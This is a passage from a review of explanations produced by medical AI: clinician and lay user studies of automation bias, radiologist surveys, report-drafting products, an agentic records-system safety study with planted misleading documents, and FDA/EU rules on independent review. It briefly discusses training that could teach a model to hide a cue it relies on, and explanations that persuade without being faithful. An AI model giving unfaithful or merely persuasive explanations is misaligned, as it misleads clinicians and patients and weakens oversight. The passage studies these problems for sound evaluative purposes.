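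One small run can't show how often this happens, especially with medical images. But rewarding explanations for sounding clinically plausible could create similar pressure. Suppose a model relies on the marker on X-rays from portable machines to diagnose pneumonia, and sometimes mentions it. Penalizing those explanations could teach the model to stop relying on the marker, or just to stop mentioning it. Training on doctors' explanations could have the same effect without any penalty, because doctors don't cite the marker. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to add the marker to X-rays or remove it, and see whether the diagnosis changed.

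## Experiments with clinicians and lay users

If training can make an explanation sound better without making it more faithful, it matters how readers respond to explanations that sound good. Researchers test this by giving people a model's advice, some of it wrong, with or without an explanation. An explanation that helps people judge the advice should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while one that only makes the advice more persuasive will lead them to accept more of both.

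### Wrong advice without explanations

Radiologists can follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each case came with an AI rating, which the researchers deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

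These drops probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised the higher figures. Measuring the harm would require a comparison with unaided readings. The results also show that right suggestions can hide differences in skill, since the two groups were less than 3 percentage points apart when the suggestions were right and almost 26 points apart when they were wrong.

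AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the AI wrongly suggested that some cancers were absent. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39% with these suggestions and 71% otherwise. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time when given these suggestions. An explanation could counteract this effect by directing the reader to a specific place in the image, or worsen it by giving the reader a reason to stop looking. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch proposed safeguards that included teaching users how a system reasons, showing the probability of each output, and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

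### Chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues tested how explanations affect reliance on imperfect AI advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, with some context about the patient. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Twenty suggestions came without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with text and 20 with both. Participants thought they were using four different models, but one classifier made all the suggestions. Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

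Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats, but when the system's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when they had text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats. Greater agreement lowers accuracy when the suggestion is wrong and raises it when the suggestion is right. A gain of about 3 points on 70% of cases offsets a loss of 7.3 points on the other 30%, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy could miss the loss.

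Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four possible combinations.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

In a revealing case, the system wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanation helped participants notice the error. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, but the radiologists rated the explanation highly and participants tended to agree. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be mostly correct if, for example, it accurately describes a pale area but attributes it to the wrong cause.

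Revealing and convincing explanations help readers judge the advice because they are as good or bad as the advice itself. In those cases, participants given both text and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone. In misleading and confusing cases, a saliency map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

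Explanation quality mattered less when participants had only text. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map, because they were more willing to accept a poor explanation in words. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively correct, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation.

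So making an explanation more correct can do harm if the diagnosis stays wrong. For instance, Li and colleagues' method of checking which objects an explanation mentions could turn an explanation that reveals a wrong diagnosis into a misleading one. These effects come from an online experiment with many comparisons, several only just significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

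A later experiment with specialists found a clear benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no support, and the other three had advice from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images. The table shows how often the advice was right and how many percentage points more accurate each advised group was than the group without support.

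| Advice | Radiologists | Advice correct | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who had this reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who had a diagnosis with little or no explanation. That difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

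Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a single, barely explained diagnosis. Radiologists given the list adopted its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, those given step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, and those given a single diagnosis did so in 25.0% to 30.6%.

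Part of their advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't, and that one case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the barely explained diagnosis. They also looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong. On these, the radiologists were 94.0% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% accurate with the barely explained diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this comparison leaves out the cases where the form of the advice probably mattered most.

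The radiologists accepted right diagnoses at similar rates whether or not the explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, they adopted 90.8% of the right diagnoses that had a correct explanation and 94.0% of those that had an incorrect one. They may have recognized the diagnosis once they saw it and paid little attention to flaws in the argument. None of the wrong diagnoses in this group came with a correct explanation, so the experiment did not include the cases that Kayser and colleagues call misleading, in which text did the most harm.

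### Skin lesions judged by the public and by physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with lay people and with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 lay participants each saw 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Depending on their group, participants also saw a heat map, similar photographs, a text explanation or nothing more. The table shows how the classifier's advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

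| Format | All photographs | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Accuracy rose the most with text explanations when the advice was right and fell the most with them when the advice was wrong. The overall differences between formats were not significant, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly more with text than with no explanation. When the advice was right, participants also accepted low-quality explanations more readily as text than as heat maps or similar photographs.

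GPT-4V wrote the text after receiving the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, with instructions to explain the diagnosis, so the text couldn't have been a record of how the classifier reached its prediction. An explanation can therefore strongly affect lay people's decisions even when the model that wrote it had no access to the process being explained.

The explanations could also mislead without being obviously false. According to Xu and colleagues, they rarely contained invented signs but often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. A lay person can see the asymmetry but needs medical knowledge to judge whether it indicates cancer.

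The 153 physicians also saw 12 photographs each, but their task was harder because the photographs showed a wide range of skin conditions and they had to type up to three diagnoses. The classifier's advice was right about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction with no explanation helped most (25.8 points) and text explanations least (17.7 points), though that difference could be due to chance.

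Wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall as far as that of the lay participants, who started at 69.7%. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician followed bad advice from the classifier and replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

Xu and colleagues addressed the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right, and a larger share of students than physicians were deferential. This is some evidence that expertise protects against deferring to the AI. However, the AI was usually wrong on only two or three photographs per person, and someone who found those photographs too difficult would count as deferential even if they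 had ignored the advice.

The same definition complicates the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, because people with less skill would be more likely to meet that definition even if they ignored the advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports Xu's view that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray, which may well be true.

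The text explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text explanations, compared with 0.08 without any AI. Physicians whose confidence tracks their accuracy can better decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

Half of the groups saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Among physicians given text explanations, this order raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Everyone who saw the advice first could then reconsider with it hidden, and their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who diagnosed first. Zewe reports a suggestion that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that the advice can draw attention to possibilities they missed.

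*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested a system that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms, but not through text written by a language model. The explanations slightly helped the 76 dermatologists in the study. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly) was 79.9% with the system's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

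### When gains outweigh losses

How often the advice is right helps determine whether an explanation raises average accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of right advice, $g$ the gain in accuracy from adding an explanation when the advice is right, and $\ell$ the loss when it is wrong. The average effect is

$$\Delta=c\,g-(1-c)\,\ell,$$

which is positive if

$$c>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

For Xu and colleagues' lay participants, adding text to the prediction raised the benefit of right advice by 4.8 points (from 8.6 to 13.4) and the cost of wrong advice by 6.5 points (from 14.6 to 21.1). Ten of the 12 predictions were right, so the average effect is

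$$\tfrac{10}{12}\times 4.8-\tfrac{2}{12}\times 6.5\approx 2.9.$$

This matches the difference between the overall gains of 7.7 and 4.8 points. If people responded to each piece of advice in the same way, the explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations raised the diagnostic accuracy of 257 medical students by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. That is an average gain of about 3.3 points, and explanations would break even if the AI were right 44% of the time. But Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found no significant benefit from correct explanations among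 111 novice medical students, while misleading ones significantly lowered accuracy. If that benefit really is zero, explanations would lower accuracy on average unless the AI were always right.

More accurate models should increase the average benefit of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment used advice from GPT-4, and models have since become much better at reading medical images. But the formula only holds if people treat each piece of advice as they did before. If users get used to a model that is nearly always right, they may check it less and lose more when it is wrong.

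Average accuracy also counts every error equally, although for someone deciding whether to see a doctor, a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, AI assistance raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 6.1 points on all photographs. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on melanomas must have improved by only about 1 point.

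Khanna and colleagues argue for showing explanations selectively. They estimate this would be worth $2.59 billion a year to healthcare, compared with $1.82 billion for always showing them. But a system would have to predict which advice is likely to be wrong, and one that could do so reliably could instead warn the user or withhold the advice.

### An undisclosed fault

Users may also want explanations to show what a system can't do. *The Illusion of Competence* tested whether they do, using 160 lay people and questions about everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes. The researchers secretly gave some of the images in greyscale to systems that explain their answers, including PJ-X and NLX-GPT, while participants saw every image in colour. Half of the participants saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. All participants rated how well the system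 recognized colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

The researchers used only questions that the systems had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so the loss of colour was the likely cause of the errors. They expected the explanations to reveal this, but explanations raised the ratings of every ability, including colour recognition. For NLX-GPT's answers about greyscale photographs, the average colour rating was 1.73 out of 5 without explanations and 2.36 with them. The ratings remained low because participants could see that the answers were wrong.

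The explanations failed to expose the fault partly because the systems could guess colours from context. NLX-GPT gave a small-scale version of a mirage answer when it was asked about the season in a greyscale photograph. It answered "fall" and mentioned green trees.

The design made the fault harder to find than it would be in regular use. Participants saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, and rated each answer separately, so they couldn't learn one system's weaknesses over time. They also didn't have to decide whether to act on an answer, so the experiment shows that explanations can improve people's opinion of a faulty system, but not how much this would affect their decisions.

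### What users prefer

Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked the four formats after using them all. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text with a saliency map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and a map alone (3.11). Yet participants had been more accurate with a map than with text when the advice was wrong. They also thought the model with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36.0 without an explanation.

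In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, although step-by-step reasoning led to the highest accuracy. A hospital that chose a system based on staff ratings could therefore overlook a useful format as well as adopt a harmful one.

Explanations can also make people trust AI too much. Khanna and colleagues report that their participants treated AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is desirable only if the system and the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify it.

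### Why the results differ

A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), also found conflicting results. It covered 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five of these, had no effect in six and reduced it in two. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice or do worse because of it.

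This tally combines different kinds of explanation, from heat maps to text, and only three of the 45 studies used large language models. A study can also find no effect because it was too small, or because explanations helped people when the advice was right but hurt them about as much when it was wrong, as may have happened in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. The tally is therefore better evidence that the effect varies than of its usual size.

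The three large experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. The last column of the table compares accuracy, in percentage points, between text explanations and advice with little or no explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | Right advice | Information besides the image | Task | Effect of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students, not radiologists | 70% | Patient context | Judge one suggested finding | No significant difference |
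| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 80% with reasoning, 75% without | Short case description | Type a diagnosis | +7.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | General public | 83% | None | Choose melanoma or mole | +2.9, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Primary care physicians | 79% | None | Type up to three diagnoses | −8.1, not significant |

Expertise probably matters most when the advice is wrong. A radiologist can compare an explanation with what the disease normally looks like, while a lay person may have little besides the explanation to go on. Yet even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise in one field may also help little in another. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were experienced in general medicine but rarely identified the skin conditions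 without help.

Jackson and colleagues' review found mixed evidence on whether experts or non-experts benefit more from AI advice in general. Nine studies found similar improvements for both groups, six found larger ones for non-experts, and two found larger ones for experts. In one study of uncertain advice, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, possibly because experts used the explanations to settle cases that the system had left open.

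Having other information to check the explanation against may also help. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had a description of the patient's symptoms as well as the scan, so they could notice if a diagnosis didn't fit the symptoms. Xu and colleagues' participants had only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is far from normal practice. But information alone isn't enough. Kayser and colleagues' participants also had context about the patient, yet when the advice was wrong they still did worse with text than with the other explanations.

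The task affects how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. When the only options are melanoma and mole, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so every failure to reject it counts as an error. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to think of the right one and may fail. Right advice can also help more on open questions, because recognizing a suggested disease is easier than recalling it unaided. This could help explain why Spitzer and colleagues found such a large gain over no support, although it doesn't explain the difference between their three kinds of advice.

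The experiments also differ in how well the quality of the explanations matched that of the advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, which a specialist had some chance of noticing. Kayser and colleagues deliberately included wrong findings with relatively correct explanations, and Xu and colleagues' text often cited real features. Explanations are most useful when they become visibly worse as the diagnosis becomes less reliable, but a model trained to write plausible sentences for any diagnosis may not produce such explanations.

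None of these experiments tested faithfulness directly, so they can't show whether more faithful explanations would have led to better decisions. The experiments were also short and mostly artificial. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, where doctors are responsible for the patient, have other sources of information and can learn a system's weaknesses over months.

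The participants were clinicians, medical students or members of the public looking at medical or everyday images, so applying the results to finance takes some guesswork. An analyst who can check a figure against the chart may catch errors more easily than a physician judging an unfamiliar rash. A customer whose insurer rejects a claim because the damage in a photograph looks old is more like Xu and colleagues' lay participants. The customer can see the rust the explanation mentions, but may not know how quickly a fresh scratch rusts.

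## Clinical products, surveys and medical-device rules

Outside experiments, more is known about what radiologists want from explanations than about how explanations affect their patients. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) from one university's hospitals for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. The 30 questions, nearly all multiple-choice, covered image-reading models in general, including ones that write no text.

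Forty-two of the 46 respondents considered explainability a precondition for trust. Yet most also said they might use a model without explainability if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists. Many of them might therefore use a model they don't trust, or they might come to trust one that has a good record. When asked how they would evaluate a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

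The table covers three of the elements that could make a model explainable and shows how many residents and senior radiologists chose each one. There were only about 14 senior radiologists, all with more than ten years' experience.

| Element | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on clinically relevant features | 70% | 86% |
| Heat maps | 65% | 79% |
| Standard radiological terms and scoring scales | 0% | 86% |

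Both groups also chose written explanations. They split completely over scoring scales, which is odd because residents learn scales such as BI-RADS too. The two groups may have understood the option differently.

Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would study a model's explanation if the model contradicted their diagnosis. Many of the seniors would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. Few residents mentioned doing either, so they would have less to compare the explanation with.

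Most of the seniors worried about bias in the training data, but only half thought explanations could reveal it. The doubt is reasonable, since explanations often leave out cues that influenced the model. Ketabi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation by changing a feature it highlights and checking whether the model's output changes.

A survey like this can show which formats radiologists would be willing to use and which tasks they want help with, but not which formats would improve their diagnoses. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the participants' favourite format was the one that misled them most. About half of Ketabi and colleagues' respondents also had little experience with machine learning, so many of them were imagining tools they had never used.

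Opinions formed after using a tool are more informative. For a position statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 specialists reviewed 60 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports, then took part in a Delphi survey, a method for finding where experts agree. According to a summary by jryoungw, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, they reached a positive consensus only for health screening, not for emergency rooms or intensive care. For screening, they considered the drafts reliable and approved of using them in hospitals where a radiologist validates every report.

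### Products that write about medical images

Commercial developers in radiology have concentrated on software that drafts reports. A report usually describes the image and then gives a conclusion, so the description serves as the explanation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported on June 25 that the FDA had not authorized any tool that drafts reports directly from images. However, some radiology practices were already using such tools in research studies approved by ethics boards.

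Several developers have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives them more regular contact with the FDA and faster review but does not allow them to sell the product. Cognita received one in March 2026 for a chest X-ray model, and Aidoc received one in June for First Read, which drafts text about four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai announced its own in November. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company describes its drafting software as investigational and notes that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization.

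Products that detect findings without drafting a report are easier to get cleared. In September 2026, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

A product can also draft a report by combining the outputs of other models. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that collects findings from AI models chosen by the practice and inserts them into each radiologist's template. Because the tool doesn't analyze the image itself, its draft can pass on a model's finding but can't add anything about why the model reported it.

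Other countries have gone further and allowed software that drafts reports. Kim (2026) reported in June that South Korea had approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestEye has long been certified to produce a standardized preliminary report alongside a heat map, according to MedImaging's *AI-Based Software for Chest X-Rays Receives CE Certification*.

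Oxipit's ChestLink issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal, without a radiologist. According to company figures in AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, ChestLink had 99% sensitivity and made no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites. No clinician reads ChestLink's reasons before it issues a report, so trust in it has to be based on its past performance.

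### The explanation engine of Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a research model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a separate "explainability engine" that produces evidence about each answer from the model's activations, gradients and attention weights, so the evidence doesn't depend on any explanation the model writes. They call these methods exploratory and not yet validated. No country has cleared the model for clinical use.

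Mall and colleagues tested whether the model represents the findings it names. For each of 41 findings, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations on X-rays with and without the finding. The resulting direction separated new cases with the finding from those without it fairly well. They then shifted the activations along each direction and recorded how the model's score for the finding's name changed.

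Subtracting the direction lowered the score for all 41 findings, which Mall and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model uses these directions. Adding the direction raised the score for 19 findings, as expected, but lowered it for 21 of the other 22. For atelectasis, the score fell by 4.4 after subtraction and by 7.4 after addition. When both changes lower the word's score, they may just be disrupting the model, so the evidence is much stronger for the 19 findings whose scores rose after addition and fell after subtraction.

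Another part of the engine maps an answer, or a single word of it, back to the image. A reader can see separately which region most affected "effusion" and which affected "left". In a test on chest X-rays, the highlighted region fell in the area marked by radiologists in 90.2% of cases, but the answer was right in only 61.2%. At least

$$90.2\%-61.2\%=29\%$$

of cases therefore combined a correctly placed region with a wrong answer. Mall and colleagues regard this as evidence of genuine visual grounding. It is weak evidence, because a region can light up without determining the answer. To find out, they would have to edit the region and ask again, as Xiong and colleagues did. A well-placed heat map beside a wrong diagnosis could also mislead a radiologist in the way that Kayser and colleagues observed with relatively correct explanations.

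The engine also gives each answer a confidence score,

$$\text{confidence}=1-(w_H H+w_D D+w_C C),$$

where the $w$ terms are weights. $H$ measures how widely the model spreads its attention at the last word, $D$ how much its attention heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) disagree, and $C$ how unstable its internal representation is from layer to layer. A correction removes the effect of tokens that attract attention whatever they contain. The score is not calibrated, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such answers are right.

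In one example, the model gave the size of a mass in the left lung as 3.5 cm. When asked whether it was sure, it repeated the figure with a corrected confidence of 0.80, and Mall and colleagues concluded that its certainty was genuine. But another example in their report gives the size as about 4 by 3 cm for the same X-ray. The two answers are close, but repeating a measurement with a steady confidence score doesn't show that it is correct. Palmer reports that Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, found them generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings.

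Mall and colleagues also showed the model a synthetic X-ray of a chest containing an apple. The model identified the apple as a breast implant and kept to this answer with high confidence when challenged. The heat map was concentrated on the apple, so it probably showed correctly what the answer depended on, even though the text was false. Harrison.ai's wider system tries to reject such unfamiliar images before the model answers.

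### Errors after release

Little public information exists on how often drafting tools mislead radiologists in routine use. Harrison.ai says in a press release that its products have processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries, with no serious incidents reported. Most of those studies probably involved its detection products, since its drafting software is still investigational.

Incident counts would also miss many of the errors that matter here. If a radiologist signs a draft with an invented finding, the error becomes part of the radiologist's report and may never be traced to the software. A correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation would rarely count as an incident.

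Small trials mostly measure speed and missed findings. In Harrison.ai's pilot study, draft reports cut reporting time by 49%. In separate internal tests, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither figure measures how often a wrong draft would make a radiologist abandon a correct reading. Mall and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which reviewers found 65.4% of drafts by the company's previous model clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports by radiologists.

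Patients who consult general chatbots have no radiologist to check the answers. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) reports that patients now see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, and that some ask AI models to help interpret their scans. It is unclear how many upload the actual images. If an upload fails, the model may describe an image it never received.

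In Mall and colleagues' comparisons with general models, some wrong readings were convincing enough that a patient would have had little reason to doubt them. The researchers asked for the findings in a chest X-ray of a patient with heart failure, and for a single diagnosis that would explain them. GPT-5.4 gave the right diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash Preview diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, citing enlarged lymph nodes that weren't there and naming a classic radiological sign. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed scarring combined with emphysema and explained how the two could produce apparently contradictory findings. Harrison.ai chose these examples to present its own model, and newer general models have since come out, so the examples can't be used to estimate current error rates.

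### Checking text before it enters the record

Hospitals can also check AI-generated text automatically before it reaches a patient's record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks with six language models in a simulated records system. The models had to document who had been told about a finding, prepare material for a cancer case conference, or update the status of a follow-up examination. The study used 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version containing a misleading document, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

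Each model completed all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. With only basic access controls, 19.4% of runs ended with a serious error in the record. Adding fixed rules, such as a check that a cited document exists and is current, reduced this to 16.7%. Adding a language model that compared each entry with the available documents reduced it to 13.2%. Even with all the checks, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error.

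The models opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited it as their source. Those citations would help a reader who opened the document and knew it was wrong, but they made the statements appear better supported under an automatic rule.

The checks also produced many false alarms. With both checks in place, only 32% of 595 blocked actions would have caused an error. The false alarms didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed, because the models could revise their entries, but in a hospital each one could take up someone's time. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a larger checking model for two of the six models, but it did not reduce errors further.

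All of this involved comparing text with text. No earlier document can confirm a sentence drafted from a new X-ray, so a checking model would have to read the X-ray too.

### Device rules in the United States and Europe

US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the first criterion excludes software intended to process or analyse a medical image. A vision-language model intended for reading X-rays therefore counts as a device, however good its explanations are. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects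 the new guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI for this reason.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other criteria. The software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Image-reading software doesn't have to meet the independent review condition to be cleared, because the condition is for exemption. The condition matters more for language models that work from text, such as one that reads a radiologist's finished report and recommends a follow-up scan.

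The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software intended for patients doesn't qualify. Under FDA guidance, existing device policies still apply to that software. But the rules depend on a product's intended use, so a general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for diagnosis may fall outside them, even if patients use it to interpret their X-rays.

Companies must show the FDA that software that counts as a medical device is safe and effective enough for its stated use. This is harder for software that drafts text than for a tool that detects one condition. Palmer reports that a draft could mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, considers it infeasible to test every finding separately.

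In the European Union, an independent organization called a notified body certifies such products under the Medical Device Regulation. HLTH's *Median Technologies' eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026) describes a recent example that finds lung nodules on CT scans and rates how suspicious they are. Like ChestLink, this software is in class IIb. AuntMinnieEurope's *Avicenna.AI secures MDR certification for AI portfolio* lists what certification covers, including clinical evaluation, risk management and surveillance after release. These requirements could reveal that a product's explanations lead doctors into errors, but the list has no separate item for whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

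### Could an unfaithful explanation permit independent review?

Whether an explanation meets the US criterion depends on what "basis" means. Suppose a language model reads a report that mentions a lung nodule and recommends a CT scan in three months. Its explanation cites the nodule's size and a clinical guideline, but the model actually made the recommendation because of the name of the referring hospital, whose patients in the training data usually had early scans. If "basis" means the medical grounds for the recommendation, the doctor can check the size and the guideline and decide whether the scan is justified. If it means whatever produced the recommendation, the doctor has not reviewed it, because the explanation omits the hospital's name.

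Summaries of the guidance by lawyers and industry suggest the first meaning. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the FDA recommends disclosing the software's purpose, the inputs it requires and how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also present relevant facts about the patient and anything important that is unknown. A developer could probably provide all of this without showing that each explanation is faithful.

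Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets the guidance as requiring enough context for clinicians to judge a recommendation using their own medical knowledge. It gives "a transparent logic pathway" as one way to provide that context. A chain of thought looks like such a pathway even when the model's answer did not depend on it. The summary also mentions disclosing the inputs used, which an explanation would fail to do if it left out the referring hospital and the model had used it.

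So an unfaithful explanation could probably satisfy the criterion if it was correct and the doctor could check it. A persuasive explanation should not satisfy it if the doctor had no means or time to check, because the doctor would then be relying primarily on the software. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether independent review is possible.

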